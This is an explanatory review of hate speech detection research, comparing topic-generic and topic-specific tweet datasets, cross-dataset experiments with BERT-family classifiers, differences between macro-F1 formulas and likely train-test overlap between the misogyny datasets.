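# Topic-generic and topic-specific hate speech datasets, and how models generalise between them

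## The two kinds of dataset and how transfer between them is measured

Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people for a group characteristic such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Large social media companies have rules against it, but their moderators cannot read every post, and a filter that looks for bad words will miss hatred expressed in polite language. Since the early 2010s, researchers have therefore trained computer models to recognise it. The models learn from datasets, which are collections of posts, usually tweets, that people have labelled.

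Topic-generic datasets contain hateful posts of any kind, while topic-specific datasets cover one kind, such as hatred of women or of immigrants. Labelling is expensive, and many kinds of hate have no labelled data, so moderators often have to use a model trained on something else. In *Emotionally Informed Hate Speech Detection*, Chiril, Pamungkas and colleagues (2021) give the example of Covid-19, when messages against Asian people spiked in Western countries. They argue that a detector trained before the pandemic on hatred of migrants would most likely have missed these messages. To measure how much worse a model performs in such cases, researchers train it on one dataset and test it on another.

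### Hate speech, topics and target groups

Researchers have not settled on one definition of hate speech. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, define it as language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. They exclude slurs in everyday banter and in quoted rap lyrics. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, list eleven criteria for an offensive tweet, including using a racial or sexist slur, stereotyping a minority, and supporting a hashtag such as #BanIslam. Read literally, their list would include a slur between friends that Davidson's team would exclude, and a model learns the definition its annotators used.

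Suppose someone writes on a town forum, "Never buy from Northmarshers, they are all cheats," about people from an imaginary place called Northmarsh. The post is hate speech because it condemns people for where they come from, whereas "Never buy from Bill, he is a cheat" is only an insult. The topic of the post, the kind of hate it expresses, is xenophobia. Its target group, the people under attack, is Northmarshers. If someone then accuses people from Southfen of the same thing, the topic stays the same but the target group changes.

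To build a topic-generic dataset from this forum, a researcher could draw a thousand posts at random and ask annotators to mark every attack on any group, whether Northmarshers or left-handed people. Such a dataset covers hate speech without limiting it to chosen topics or groups. To build a topic-specific dataset, she could choose a topic first, search the forum for the word "Northmarsh", and ask only whether each post attacks Northmarshers. A post that praises Northmarsh and sneers at left-handed people would then be grouped with the harmless posts, because annotators were not asked about left-handed people.

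Many of the tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled as racism concern Islam and Judaism, so the topic is named after race but the targets are religious groups. The word "domain" is also ambiguous. Chiril and colleagues note that studies of "cross-domain" classification use it as a synonym for dataset, while other papers use it to mean the topic or the platform the posts came from. A "cross-domain" result may therefore concern a new kind of hate or only another dataset about the same kind.

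### How a classifier learns, and why its own test flatters it

Most models in recent experiments start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned the general patterns of a language from a huge body of text. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. To turn such a model into a hate speech classifier, researchers add a small layer that outputs the probability that a post is hateful, then train the network on labelled posts. After each batch of posts, the training algorithm compares the network's output with the human labels and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. This process is called fine-tuning, and it does not take long. Chiril and colleagues, for example, trained their BERT model for three passes through the data.

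A classifier learns to use any feature that helps predict the labels. If most of the hateful posts in a dataset happen to mention one television programme, the classifier learns to use the programme's name as evidence of hate.

Researchers usually test a model on posts that they held back from training. *What Did You Learn To Hate?* (Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues, 2023), for instance, used 75% of a dataset for training, 20% for testing and 5% for tuning when the dataset had no predefined split. The score on the held-back test posts is the within-dataset score. Its weakness is that these posts came from the same searches in the same weeks as the training posts, went to the same annotators, and sometimes have the same authors. A model that relies on mentions of the television programme will therefore do well on them too.

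*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), a review of the field, explains that a within-dataset score estimates generalisation, meaning performance on data that differ from the training data, only if the training posts, the test posts and all future posts come from the same distribution. The review concludes that this is false for the existing datasets and that researchers had severely overestimated their models. In one set of experiments, BERT models lost between 2 and 30 points when they were tested on another dataset. Cross-dataset testing, which some papers call cross-application or cross-domain testing, is the more realistic check.

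When a model is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, the topic may change, but so do the search terms, the dates, the annotators and their definition of hate. The drop in score reflects all of these changes together, so judging how much of it is due to the topic requires knowing how each team built its dataset.

### The six datasets behind the main experiments

The most direct comparisons of the two kinds of dataset, by Chiril et al. and Bourgeade et al., use the same six collections of English tweets. Davidson and Founta, each named after its first author, are topic-generic. Waseem, HatEval and two misogyny datasets, AMI-IberEval and AMI-Evalita, are topic-specific.

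Davidson's team began with Hatebase, a public list of words and phrases that internet users had reported as hate speech. They searched Twitter for those terms and found 33,458 users. They then downloaded all 85.4 million of these users' tweets and drew about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three paid crowdworkers judged each tweet, and the majority decided its label. Of the 24,802 tweets that got a label, only 5% were hate speech, 76% were offensive but not hateful, and about 17% were neither.

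That last group, which later studies treat as the normal class, is an unusual sample of harmless language because every tweet in it also matched the list. Some of these tweets contain words such as "charlie" and "bird". The list has many such entries, and *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) points out that it even includes "India", which people almost always use innocently. The annotators also tended to see racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist words as merely offensive, so a study that discards the offensive class also discards much of the sexist language.

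Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, tried to stay closer to ordinary Twitter. They collected Twitter's free 1% sample from 30 March to 9 April 2017, some 32 million tweets, and filtered out spam, retweets and non-English tweets. Abusive tweets make up between 0.1% and 3% of the total, depending on the type, so a purely random sample would have contained very few of them. They therefore took 70,000 tweets at random and added 10,000 that a sentiment program had scored as strongly negative and that contained at least one offensive word. Five crowdworkers labelled each tweet as abusive, hateful, spam or normal.

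About 7.5% of the judgments were "hateful" and 59% were "normal". Most of the normal class is everyday chatter collected without search terms, unlike the normal class of every other dataset here. A larger release of 99,799 tweets followed, 4,948 (5%) of them hateful. Both later studies use this release.

Waseem and Hovy searched by hand for common slurs against minorities, noted which terms and accounts kept coming up, and then collected 136,052 tweets over two months. Their final list of 17 search terms includes "islam terrorism", "feminazi" and "MKR", the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. They labelled 16,914 of the tweets themselves and had an outside annotator review the labels. They found 3,383 sexist tweets from 613 users, 1,972 racist tweets from nine users, and 11,559 tweets that were neither, so almost a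 third of the dataset is hateful. The tweets that were neither came from the same searches, and in one of them the user argues that banning Muslims from entering a country solves nothing.

Later studies split this dataset into a sexism half and a racism half. Waseem and Hovy provided only one normal class, so Bourgeade and colleagues put the same normal tweets in both halves. The halves therefore overlap more than two separate datasets normally would.

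*Misogyny Detection in Twitter* (Pamungkas, Basile and Patti) defines misogyny as hate speech that targets women. The two AMI (Automatic Misogyny Identification) datasets come from shared tasks, competitions where the organisers publish labelled data and teams submit systems. *Overview of the task on automatic misogyny identification at IberEval 2018* (Fersini, Rosso and Anzovino, 2018) describes the one that covered Spanish and English. The Evalita competition, later the same year, covered Italian and English. The English part of AMI-IberEval has 3,977 tweets, 47% of them misogynous. AMI-Evalita has 5,000, of which 45% are misogynous.

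The *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* describes three ways the organisers collected tweets. They searched for typical insults, monitored the accounts of likely victims, such as well-known feminists and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign in the video game world, and downloaded the past tweets of users who openly declared their hatred of women. Six experts labelled the Evalita tweets. The normal class includes plain rudeness, such as a tweet that directs a word usually reserved for women at an account named after the Italian footballer Chiellini. It may also include other kinds of hate, since the annotators looked only for misogyny.

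HatEval, the dataset of a 2019 competition, has 13,000 tweets, half about women and half about immigrants. Its organisers collected new tweets between July and September 2018 in the same three ways. Crowdworkers and two experts labelled around 42% of the tweets as hateful towards the group in question. The remaining tweets form the normal class.

Most of the tweets in HatEval's women's half came from the AMI datasets. Training a model on AMI and testing it on that half is therefore largely a test within one collection, and unless the researcher removes the shared tweets, some of the test data may also be in the training data. These three misogyny datasets provide much less independent evidence than three separate collections would.

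To train one model on several of these datasets, researchers have to reduce the different labels to two, hateful and normal, so racism, sexism and misogyny all become "hateful". Bourgeade and colleagues removed duplicates and retweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets, then dropped the offensive, abusive and spam classes. The table gives the numbers that remained.

| Dataset | Kind | Tweets | Hateful | Share hateful |
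|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | generic | 5,590 | 1,430 | 25.6% |
| Founta | generic | 57,355 | 4,119 | 7.2% |
| Waseem, sexism | specific | 14,531 | 3,216 | 22.1% |
| Waseem, racism | specific | 13,272 | 1,957 | 14.7% |
| AMI-IberEval | specific | 3,977 | 1,851 | 46.5% |
| AMI-Evalita | specific | 5,000 | 2,245 | 44.9% |
| HatEval, women | specific | 6,472 | 2,845 | 44.0% |
| HatEval, immigrants | specific | 6,499 | 2,617 | 40.3% |

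The cut changes Davidson most. It raises the hateful share from 6% to 26% and removes the tweets that are rude but not hateful, which were the reason Davidson's team built the dataset. Bourgeade and colleagues also train on mixtures of several datasets, and they concede that this combines incompatible normal classes.

### Precision, recall and two versions of macro-F1

Accuracy, the share of posts that a model labels correctly, is a poor guide when one class is rare. On Founta's two-class version, a model that calls everything normal is right 93% of the time. Researchers therefore report other numbers as well. Precision is the share of the posts flagged as hateful that really are hateful. Recall is the share of the hateful posts that the model flags. F1 combines them in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers:

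F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The normal class also has a precision, a recall and an F1, calculated in the same way. Macro-F1 combines the two classes into one figure and gives each the same weight, however rare it is. Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that researchers use the name for two different formulas. "Averaged F1" is the mean of the two classes' F1 scores. "F1 of averages" is the harmonic mean of the average precision and the average recall.

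A model that rarely flags posts might flag only three, two of them correctly, in a set of 1,000 posts that contains 150 hateful ones. Of the 997 posts it doesn't flag, 849 are normal.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful class | 2/3 = 0.667 | 2/150 = 0.013 | 0.026 |
| Normal class | 849/997 = 0.852 | 849/850 = 0.999 | 0.919 |
| Mean | 0.759 | 0.506 | 0.473 |

Averaged F1, in the bottom right corner, is about 0.47. F1 of averages is the harmonic mean of average precision (0.759) and average recall (0.506), or about 0.61. This second score looks almost acceptable, even though the model missed 148 of 150 hateful posts.

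A model that flags nothing scores 0.459 under both formulas, if its precision on the hateful class is counted as zero. Adding two lucky hits and one false alarm raises averaged F1 by about 0.01 and F1 of averages by about 0.15.

Opitz and Burst worked out where the difference comes from. With P and R for the precision and recall of the hateful class, and p and r for those of the normal class, their general result comes down to this:

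gap = (P × r − p × R)² / [(P + R) × (p + r) × (P + R + p + r)]

F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1. The gap grows when a model has high precision and low recall on one class and the reverse on the other, as the timid model does, and it can reach 0.5. The choice of formula can change which of two models scores higher. This matters for hate speech because a model tested on an unfamiliar kind of hate may well flag very little. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 and ask researchers to at least state which one they used.

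Comparing macro-F1 scores across test sets can also mislead, even when they are computed with the same formula. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that macro-F1 depends on how common each class is. For example, suppose a model catches 60% of hateful posts and clears 90% of normal ones on every test set. Its macro-F1 is 0.67 on a test set with 7% hateful posts, roughly Founta's share, and 0.75 on one with 45%, as in the misogyny datasets. The mean of the two recalls would be 0.75 in each case, but the studies that compare generic and specific datasets mostly report macro-F1. Opitz's analysis also shows that random guessing between two classes scores up to about 0.5, so a model that scores 0.5 on a new dataset has shown no skill there.

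Chiril and colleagues use both formulas. For models trained on generic datasets, they report F1 of averages. For example, they report a precision of 0.680 and a recall of 0.601 with an F1 of 0.638, which is their harmonic mean. Their results for models trained on topic-specific datasets mix the two formulas. When their simplest model is tested on hatred of immigrants, the precision is 0.572, the recall 0.546 and the F1 0.470, but the harmonic mean would be 0.559. In the same row, BERT's F1 of 0.578 is the harmonic mean. Some of the difference between their generic and topic-specific results may therefore come from the formulas used.

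## Experiments that train on one kind of dataset and test on the other

Two studies compare topic-generic and topic-specific datasets directly, and three researchers, Patricia Chiril, Farah Benamara and Véronique Moriceau, worked on both. Chiril and colleagues published the first in 2021, and Bourgeade and colleagues published the second in 2023, using newer models and many more pairings of datasets. The models are small by today's standards (the largest in the 2023 study has 355 million parameters), so the scores are useful for comparing datasets but are weak evidence of what a current system could do.

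### Generic training against a mixture of specific datasets

Chiril and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, they trained a model on either Davidson or Founta and tested it on each topic-specific dataset. In the other, they trained a model on the combined training portions of all the topic-specific datasets and tested it on the test portion of each.

Both experiments used the same six models. The simplest is a linear classifier that gives a weight to each word and short phrase. Two are LSTMs, neural networks that process a text word by word, and one is a CNN, a network that detects patterns in runs of two to four words. The last two, ELMo and BERT, build on pretrained language models.

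The table gives the best macro-F1 for each test set. The mixture's published scores use two different macro-F1 formulas, so the last column gives the mixture's best score recalculated from the published precision and recall. The recalculated score is the F1 of averages, the formula used for the generic results.

| Test set | Best model trained on a generic dataset | Best model trained on the specific mixture | Mixture, recalculated |
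|---|---|---|---|
| Racism (Waseem) | 0.723 (BERT, Founta) | 0.802 | 0.808 |
| Sexism (Waseem) | 0.606 (ELMo, Davidson) | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| Xenophobia (HatEval, immigrants) | 0.651 (BERT, Founta) | 0.578 | 0.578 |
| Misogyny (AMI-Evalita) | 0.680 (LSTM, Davidson) | 0.704 | 0.704 |
| Misogyny (AMI-IberEval) | 0.677 (LSTM, Davidson) | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Misogyny (HatEval, women) | 0.652 (CNN, Davidson) | 0.615 | 0.648 |

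The mixture is far ahead on sexism and AMI-IberEval, comfortably ahead on racism, and slightly ahead on AMI-Evalita, but it is behind on xenophobia. It also seems to be behind on the women's half of HatEval, but when both columns are calculated with the same formula, the gap is only 0.004, which is a tie.

On sexism, the generic models do little better than chance. Chiril and colleagues report recall averaged over the two classes, and random guessing scores 0.5 on that measure whatever the class balance. Their twelve generic runs on Waseem's sexist tweets (six models, two training sets) scored between 0.501 and 0.586, while the six models trained on the mixture scored between 0.790 and 0.829.

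From results like these, the team concluded that training on a combination of topic-specific datasets works better than training on one topic-generic dataset. The combination did do better on four of the six test sets, but it is harder to tell whether topic is the reason, because the two experiments differ in several other ways.

### Other differences between the two settings

The biggest one is that the mixture always contained tweets from the dataset under test. When BERT scored 0.817 on Waseem's sexist tweets, its training data included 2,253 other sexist tweets from the same searches and the same annotators. The models trained on Founta or Davidson had seen nothing from Waseem. So the experiment compares a model that already knows the dataset with one that doesn't, and the topic is only part of what the first model knows. (Chiril and colleagues also ran tests that leave a whole topic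 out of the mixture, which takes this head start away.)

The test tweets also differ. Chiril and colleagues scored the generic models on the whole of each specific dataset, none of which had been used in training, but they could score the models trained on the mixture only on the held-back portions. For sexism, the generic models were tested on 14,532 tweets and the mixture-trained models on 4,336. If the held-back portion of a dataset is harder or easier than the rest, the comparison is skewed. This matters most for datasets whose test portion isn't a random sample, such as HatEval and AMI-Evalita.

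Chiril and colleagues compared their models with the competitors' on the official test sets published for the two AMI competitions, Evalita and IberEval. This is the only comparison in which all the models were tested on the same data. It uses accuracy, which is acceptable here because the classes are fairly even. A model that labels every tweet "not misogynous" would get 54% on Evalita and 61% on IberEval.

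| System | AMI-Evalita | AMI-IberEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best model trained on Founta | 0.597 | 0.697 |
| Best model trained on Davidson | 0.610 | 0.658 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.605 | 0.783 |
| Best model trained on the specific mixture | 0.706 | 0.848 |
| Winner of the competition | 0.704 | 0.913 |

In a like-for-like comparison, the mixture still scores higher, by about 10 points on Evalita and 15 on IberEval. Neural networks trained on Founta's 39,700 tweets did no better on Evalita than the organisers' baseline, a simple linear classifier that used 1,000 words and was trained on the competition's own 4,000 tweets. On IberEval, the organisers' baseline beat the best generic model by almost nine points.

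Chiril and colleagues overstate some of these results. They report that BERT, trained on the mixture, improved on both baselines by more than 10%. That is true for Evalita, but on IberEval the gain is 6.5 points, or 8% in relative terms. Their "small improvement" over the Evalita winner is a difference of two tweets out of 1,000.

The training sets also differed in size. The mixture had about 10,200 hateful tweets, five to seven times as many as Davidson (1,430) and the version of Founta that Chiril and colleagues trained on (1,930). A larger training set usually gives a better classifier, whatever its topic, and the team ran no test with equal sizes.

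The shares of hateful tweets differ too: 5% in Founta, 26% in Davidson and at least 30% in the mixture. A model trained on few hateful tweets tends to flag few in testing. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022), a study of hate against different groups, resampled every dataset to 30% hateful and 70% normal before comparing them, because earlier work had shown that the balance affects generalisation. Yin and Zubiaga cite evidence that a larger proportion of abusive posts helps a model on dissimilar datasets, but they also conclude that research has not consistently shown which dataset properties make models generalise.

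Size and balance both favour the mixture. The generic side has a small advantage because each of its scores in the table is the best of twelve runs, compared with six for each mixture score.

### Every dataset against every other

Bourgeade and colleagues trained a model on each of their eight datasets and on several mixtures, then tested every model on all eight test sets. This shows how a model trained on one topic-specific dataset performs on another, which the earlier comparison of generic and mixed training could not show.

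The experiments used five pretrained models. RoBERTa-base is an improved version of BERT, and T5-base writes its answer as text, in this case the word "hateful" or "normal". fBERT and HateBERT are versions of BERT with extra training on offensive social media posts. The fifth, ToxDectRoBERTa, is a larger RoBERTa that its makers had already trained on Founta. It may therefore have seen some of Founta's test tweets, which could have inflated its score of 85.92 there. The other four scored between 79 and 81.

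RoBERTa-base has no earlier training on hate speech, so its results are the easiest to interpret. The table shows its macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. "Gender mixture" combines the two AMI datasets with HatEval's women half and Waseem's sexism half. "Race mixture" combines HatEval's immigrant half with Waseem's racism half. The second column gives the score of a model that labels every tweet normal, calculated from the class shares.

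| Test set | Nothing flagged | Trained on the same dataset | Davidson | Founta | Davidson + Founta | Gender mixture | Race mixture | All specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 42.7 | 93.30 | 93.30 | 82.50 | 91.60 | 62.20 | 47.75 | 68.22 |
| Founta | 48.1 | 80.84 | 74.50 | 80.84 | 80.49 | 57.60 | 54.14 | 61.17 |
| AMI-Evalita | 35.1 | 69.58 | 60.68 | 58.51 | 56.97 | 86.33 | 35.92 | 86.89 |
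| HatEval, women | 36.6 | 56.88 | 46.39 | 55.17 | 49.45 | 52.69 | 37.02 | 53.65 |
| AMI-IberEval | 37.9 | 88.76 | 60.50 | 62.96 | 68.89 | 92.12 | 38.66 | 92.84 |
| Waseem, sexism | 43.8 | 87.11 | 51.55 | 51.11 | 51.63 | 85.66 | 43.96 | 88.53 |
| HatEval, immigrants | 36.7 | 38.24 | 47.79 | 56.76 | 63.71 | 37.69 | 40.44 | 38.06 |
| Waseem, racism | 46.0 | 86.27 | 56.89 | 75.52 | 70.72 | 46.30 | 85.90 | 88.00 |

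Within-dataset scores range from 38 to 93, so some of these datasets are hard even for a model trained on them. HatEval is by far the hardest.

Models generalise fairly well between the two generic datasets. A model trained on Founta loses 11 points when tested on Davidson, and one trained on Davidson loses 6 when tested on Founta. Bourgeade and colleagues take this as a sign that the two datasets contain much the same kind of knowledge about hate.

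Scores drop more when models train on a generic dataset and test on a specific one, and the size of the drop varies a lot. It is 9 to 11 points on AMI-Evalita, 26 to 28 on AMI-IberEval and 36 on Waseem's sexist tweets, where a score of 51 is hardly better than guessing. The drop also depends on which generic dataset is used. On racism, it is 11 points after training on Founta and 29 after training on Davidson. All five models did better on Waseem's racism half and HatEval's immigrant half after training on Founta than after training on Davidson, but the reverse was true on AMI-Evalita.

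A model trained on Davidson and Founta together beats the models trained on either one alone on the immigrant portion of HatEval (63.71) and on AMI-IberEval (68.89), but does worse than both on AMI-Evalita (56.97). Bourgeade and colleagues say only that combining the datasets tends to reduce the worst losses, which fits their numbers.

In the other direction, from specific to generic, the model trained on all six specific datasets scores 68.22 on Davidson and 61.17 on Founta, about 25 and 20 points below the within-dataset scores. The mixture's breadth helped little, although the paper credits it for the lead over the gender and race mixtures. In the appendix, which gives results for single datasets, RoBERTa scores 68.02 on Davidson when trained on Waseem's sexism half alone, and 61.92 on Founta when trained on HatEval's immigrant half alone. (The last two columns of the appendix table are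 headed "Gndr", for gender, but should be headed "Race", since their within-dataset scores are those of the two race datasets.) The mixture has some 37,000 training tweets and the best single datasets have 4,500 to 11,000, yet they did about equally well, so more data on the same few topics didn't help the models generalise to generic hate speech.

The models do worst when they are trained on one topic and tested on another. On the four gender test sets, the model trained on the race mixture scores 35.92, 37.02, 38.66 and 43.96, while a model that flags nothing scores 35.1, 36.6, 37.9 and 43.8. The model trained on the gender mixture is similarly close to this floor on the two race test sets. A RoBERTa trained on hatred of Muslims and immigrants flags practically no hatred of women, and one trained on hatred of women flags practically no hatred of immigrants or Muslims. The generic models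 do poorly on specific topics but nearly always score well above the floor.

In Bourgeade and colleagues' tables, T5 trained on the gender mixture gains about 4 points on HatEval's immigrant half, from 38.73 to 42.98, but both scores are close to the floor of 36.7. Their text treats this gain as a sign of transfer across topics but attributes it to Waseem's racism half, where T5 scores 46.49, against 87.03 when trained on that half itself.

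### The HatEval reversal

HatEval's immigrant half is the only test on which both teams found that generic training beat specific training. The evidence from Chiril and colleagues is thin because it rests on a single run, BERT trained on Founta, which scored 0.651. The other eleven generic runs on that test scored between 0.546 and 0.592, about level with the mixture's 0.578. But in the later study, all five models scored between 19 and 28 points higher on the immigrant test when trained on Founta than when trained on HatEval's own immigrant tweets.

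Generic data probably did best on hatred of immigrants because of the test set rather than the topic. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) built that test set, HatEval, for the competition described in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*. The basic task in English drew 69 entries, whose average macro-F1 was 0.448, slightly below the organisers' simple word-based classifier. The winner scored 0.651 and the runner-up only 0.571. Entries for the Spanish version, which was built in the same way, averaged 0.682, so the problem is in the English data rather than the design.

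Basile and colleagues also looked at the 569 tweets, nearly a fifth of the test set, that all three of the top English systems got wrong. In 507 cases the systems had flagged a harmless tweet, such as one about the writer's mother, who shows off her new shoes and jokingly calls herself a bitch. Models trained on HatEval's training tweets flagged far too many of its test tweets.

Both teams suspect that the training and test tweets differ. Chiril and colleagues suggest that this is because the organisers collected the two sets at different times. That explanation fits the women's half, where most of the training tweets came from the older AMI collections. It fits the immigrant half less well, because the organisers collected most of those tweets within three months, yet the reversal is largest there. Bourgeade and colleagues describe only a "significant distribution shift" and do not suggest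 a cause.

Two scores in the paper's appendix support this view. RoBERTa trained on HatEval's immigrant tweets scores 38.24 on HatEval's own immigrant test and 70.09 on Waseem's racist tweets, which other people collected years earlier with different search terms and which mostly concern Islam. The model clearly learned something usable about hatred of outsiders but couldn't apply it to HatEval's test. The reversal is therefore weak evidence for generic training, because the topic-specific models were tested on data that didn't resemble their training data.

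### Where the gains from gender mixtures come from

Surprisingly, a model trained on the gender mixture scores higher on AMI-Evalita (86.33) than one trained on Evalita itself (69.58). Bourgeade and colleagues count results like this among the successes of topic-specific mixtures, and conclude that models can generalise well within a topic when they learn from several datasets about it.

The appendix shows that the improvement comes from HatEval's women half. RoBERTa trained only on that half scores 86.77 on the Evalita test, against 69.58 when trained on Evalita's official training data. The best of the 26 entries in the original competition reached an accuracy of 70.4%.

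One reason the model trained on Evalita scores low is that the training and test tweets contain different mixes of misogyny. The *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* reports that general insults, labelled "discredit", make up 57% of the misogynous tweets in training and 31% in the test. Claims of male superiority rise from 8% to 27%, and tweets aimed at a particular woman from 59% to 87%. This difference explains the low score of 69.58, but not why training on HatEval gives a much better one.

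The likely explanation is that some test tweets were in the training data. If the AMI tweets that HatEval reuses include some of the 1,000 Evalita test tweets, a model could memorise them with their labels and classify them correctly without learning anything general about misogyny. Bourgeade and colleagues don't report removing tweets shared between datasets. The overlap is an inference, because neither they nor the HatEval organisers report how many tweets are shared, but several patterns in the results fit it.

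The results fit the order of the competitions, which was IberEval, then Evalita, then HatEval. For all five models, training on a later dataset gives a higher score on an earlier test than training on the earlier dataset does. Models trained on HatEval beat those trained on Evalita on the Evalita test, and both beat models trained on IberEval on the IberEval test (for RoBERTa, 92.61 and 92.43 against 88.76). The reverse doesn't happen. Training on IberEval gives 60.53 on the Evalita test, against 69.58 for training on Evalita, and 42.64 on the part of the HatEval test about women, against 56.88 for training on HatEval. This pattern would be expected if later competitions reused tweets from earlier ones.

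The gains from mixing also appear only where sharing is possible. With RoBERTa, training on the gender mixture raises the score by 17 points on Evalita and 3 on IberEval, but lowers it by 4 on HatEval's women test and 1 on Waseem's sexism half. If the mixture had taught the model a broader idea of misogyny, it should have helped on those last two tests as well.

HatEval's tweets about women don't seem to be especially good training material in general. On Waseem's sexist tweets, which have no connection with the AMI collections, RoBERTa scores 68.11 after training on HatEval, 71.14 after training on Evalita and 74.93 after training on IberEval.

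The earlier study provides an unintended check on whether duplicate tweets explain the gain from mixing datasets. The HatEval organisers released 5,000 tweets about women for training and development, but Chiril and colleagues list only 2,701 in their mixture, although they kept all 5,000 immigrant tweets. They presumably dropped tweets they already had from the AMI datasets. Their mixture was otherwise much like the later one, and BERT trained on it scored 0.704 on Evalita and 0.840 on IberEval. These scores are similar to those of the five later models when each was trained on the test's own dataset, which were 67 to 73 on Evalita and 84 to 89 on IberEval. The later gender mixture scored higher, at 83 to 89 and 92 to 93. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but the mixture that apparently lacked the duplicates did not show the gain.

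A smaller leak may affect the Waseem dataset, whose two halves share their normal tweets. If Bourgeade and colleagues split each half separately into training and test portions, about three quarters of the normal tweets in the sexism test are also in the racism training data, already labelled normal. The sexism test would then be easier for any model trained on both halves. All five models do score 1 to 3 points higher on that test when trained on the mixture of all six specific datasets than when trained on the sexism data alone. The gender mixture, which leaves out the racism half, shows no consistent gain. These differences are small, and Bourgeade and colleagues publish one score per pairing with no measure of variation between runs, so this leak is less certain than the other.

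Mixing datasets can still be useful. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, compared many more datasets, removed near-duplicate tweets to avoid this kind of overlap, and still found that combining datasets helped produce more robust models. But the 17 points on Evalita can't be used to estimate the size of the benefit.

### Same topic, different dataset

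Pairs of datasets that share a topic but no tweets help show what the topic contributes. The appendix has one good example, in which a model is trained on one of the misogyny datasets and tested on Waseem's sexist tweets, which Waseem and Hovy collected in a separate project. Misogyny and sexism are similar but not identical topics, and the target group is nearly the same.

| Training data | Waseem sexism test, range over five models | RoBERTa-base |
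|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 51.1 to 54.1 | 51.55 |
| Founta | 51.1 to 61.5 | 51.11 |
| HatEval, women | 64.4 to 68.9 | 68.11 |
| AMI-Evalita | 63.7 to 74.3 | 71.14 |
| AMI-IberEval | 67.7 to 74.9 | 74.93 |
| Waseem, sexism | 85.8 to 87.1 | 87.11 |

All five models do better when trained on any of the three misogyny datasets than on either generic one. Size can't be the reason. AMI-IberEval has 3,120 training tweets and Davidson has 4,293, and each includes between 1,000 and 1,500 hateful tweets. Founta has 44,048 training tweets, but models trained on it do far worse than those trained on AMI-IberEval. This is better evidence for the value of topic-specific data than the headline comparisons, because none of these models was trained on the test dataset.

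It also gives a rough idea of how much of the loss is due to the topic. RoBERTa drops about 36 points when it trains on a generic dataset instead of Waseem's own sexist tweets, and between 12 and 19 points when it trains on misogyny from another source. So a third to a half of the loss remains when the topic is nearly the same, and must come from something else, such as the search terms, the annotators' definition or the period. The rest is an upper limit on the topic's effect, because the misogyny datasets also differ from Davidson and Founta in how they were collected and have a much larger share of hateful tweets.

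The advantage of training on the same topic nearly disappears when the test is reversed. Averaged over the five models, training on Waseem's sexism half gives 62.6 on AMI-Evalita, and training on Davidson gives 62.3. On AMI-IberEval, Waseem's sexism half gives 71.8 and Founta 69.7. Two datasets can share a topic label and still contain different kinds of hate. Training on sexist remarks about the contestants on a cooking show is barely more useful for recognising insults and threats against women than training on a decent generic dataset.

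For hatred of religious and ethnic groups, training on generic data works at least as well as training on topic-specific data. On Waseem's racism half, the five models average 73.4 after training on Founta, which is generic, and 71.2 after training on HatEval's immigrant tweets. On HatEval's immigrant test, they average 64.5 after training on Founta and 46.4 after training on Waseem's racism half. However, the two specific datasets cover hatred of different groups, mainly Muslims in Waseem and immigrants in HatEval, so they match each other less well than the misogyny and sexism datasets do. The HatEval test also has the problems already described.

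Neither team evened out the shares of hateful tweets before training in any of these pairings. An experiment with equal numbers of hateful tweets on each side, and with the shared tweets removed, would show whether the misogyny datasets' lead on Waseem is due to their focus on misogyny.

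## Experiments that leave out a topic or a target group

When a new wave of hatred emerges, like the one against Asian people during the pandemic, moderators usually have labelled posts about other kinds of hate but none about the new kind. Researchers can imitate this situation by splitting existing datasets so that the topic or group in the test set never appears in the training set.

### Three topics in training, the fourth in the test

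Chiril and colleagues sorted their topic-specific data into four topics: racism and sexism (both from Waseem), xenophobia (HatEval's tweets about immigrants) and misogyny (the two AMI datasets plus HatEval's tweets about women). They trained their six models on three topics and tested them on the fourth. In a harder version, they grouped the topics by target, with sexism and misogyny under "women" and racism and xenophobia under "ethnicity", then trained on one group and tested on the other.

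They conclude that people who lack data on one kind of hate can use existing data on other kinds. Their CNN did best on all four unseen topics, with macro-F1 scores of 0.602 on racism, 0.674 on sexism, 0.655 on misogyny and 0.595 on xenophobia.

These scores use F1 of averages, the formula that favours models that flag almost nothing. On racism, the CNN's recall averaged over the two classes is 0.506, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Its accuracy is 0.853, the same as a model that calls every tweet normal, since 11,316 of the 13,273 tweets are. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the CNN flagged about 40 tweets, of which about 26 were racist, so it missed almost 99% of the dataset's 1,957 racist tweets. Its averaged F1 would be about 0.47, against 0.46 for a model that flags nothing. By the same arithmetic, it caught about 290 of the 3,216 sexist tweets, or 9%.

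The table gives the highest averaged recall that any model reached on each topic. The first two columns come from the experiments in the previous section. The first column covers only the held-out test portions, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Test topic | Topic included in training | Generic training (Founta or Davidson) | Topic left out | Every topic with the same target left out |
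|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 0.844 | 0.742 | 0.506 | 0.504 |
| Sexism | 0.829 | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.504 |
| Misogyny | 0.697 | 0.658 | 0.652 | 0.532 |
| Xenophobia | 0.596 | 0.652 | 0.593 | 0.534 |

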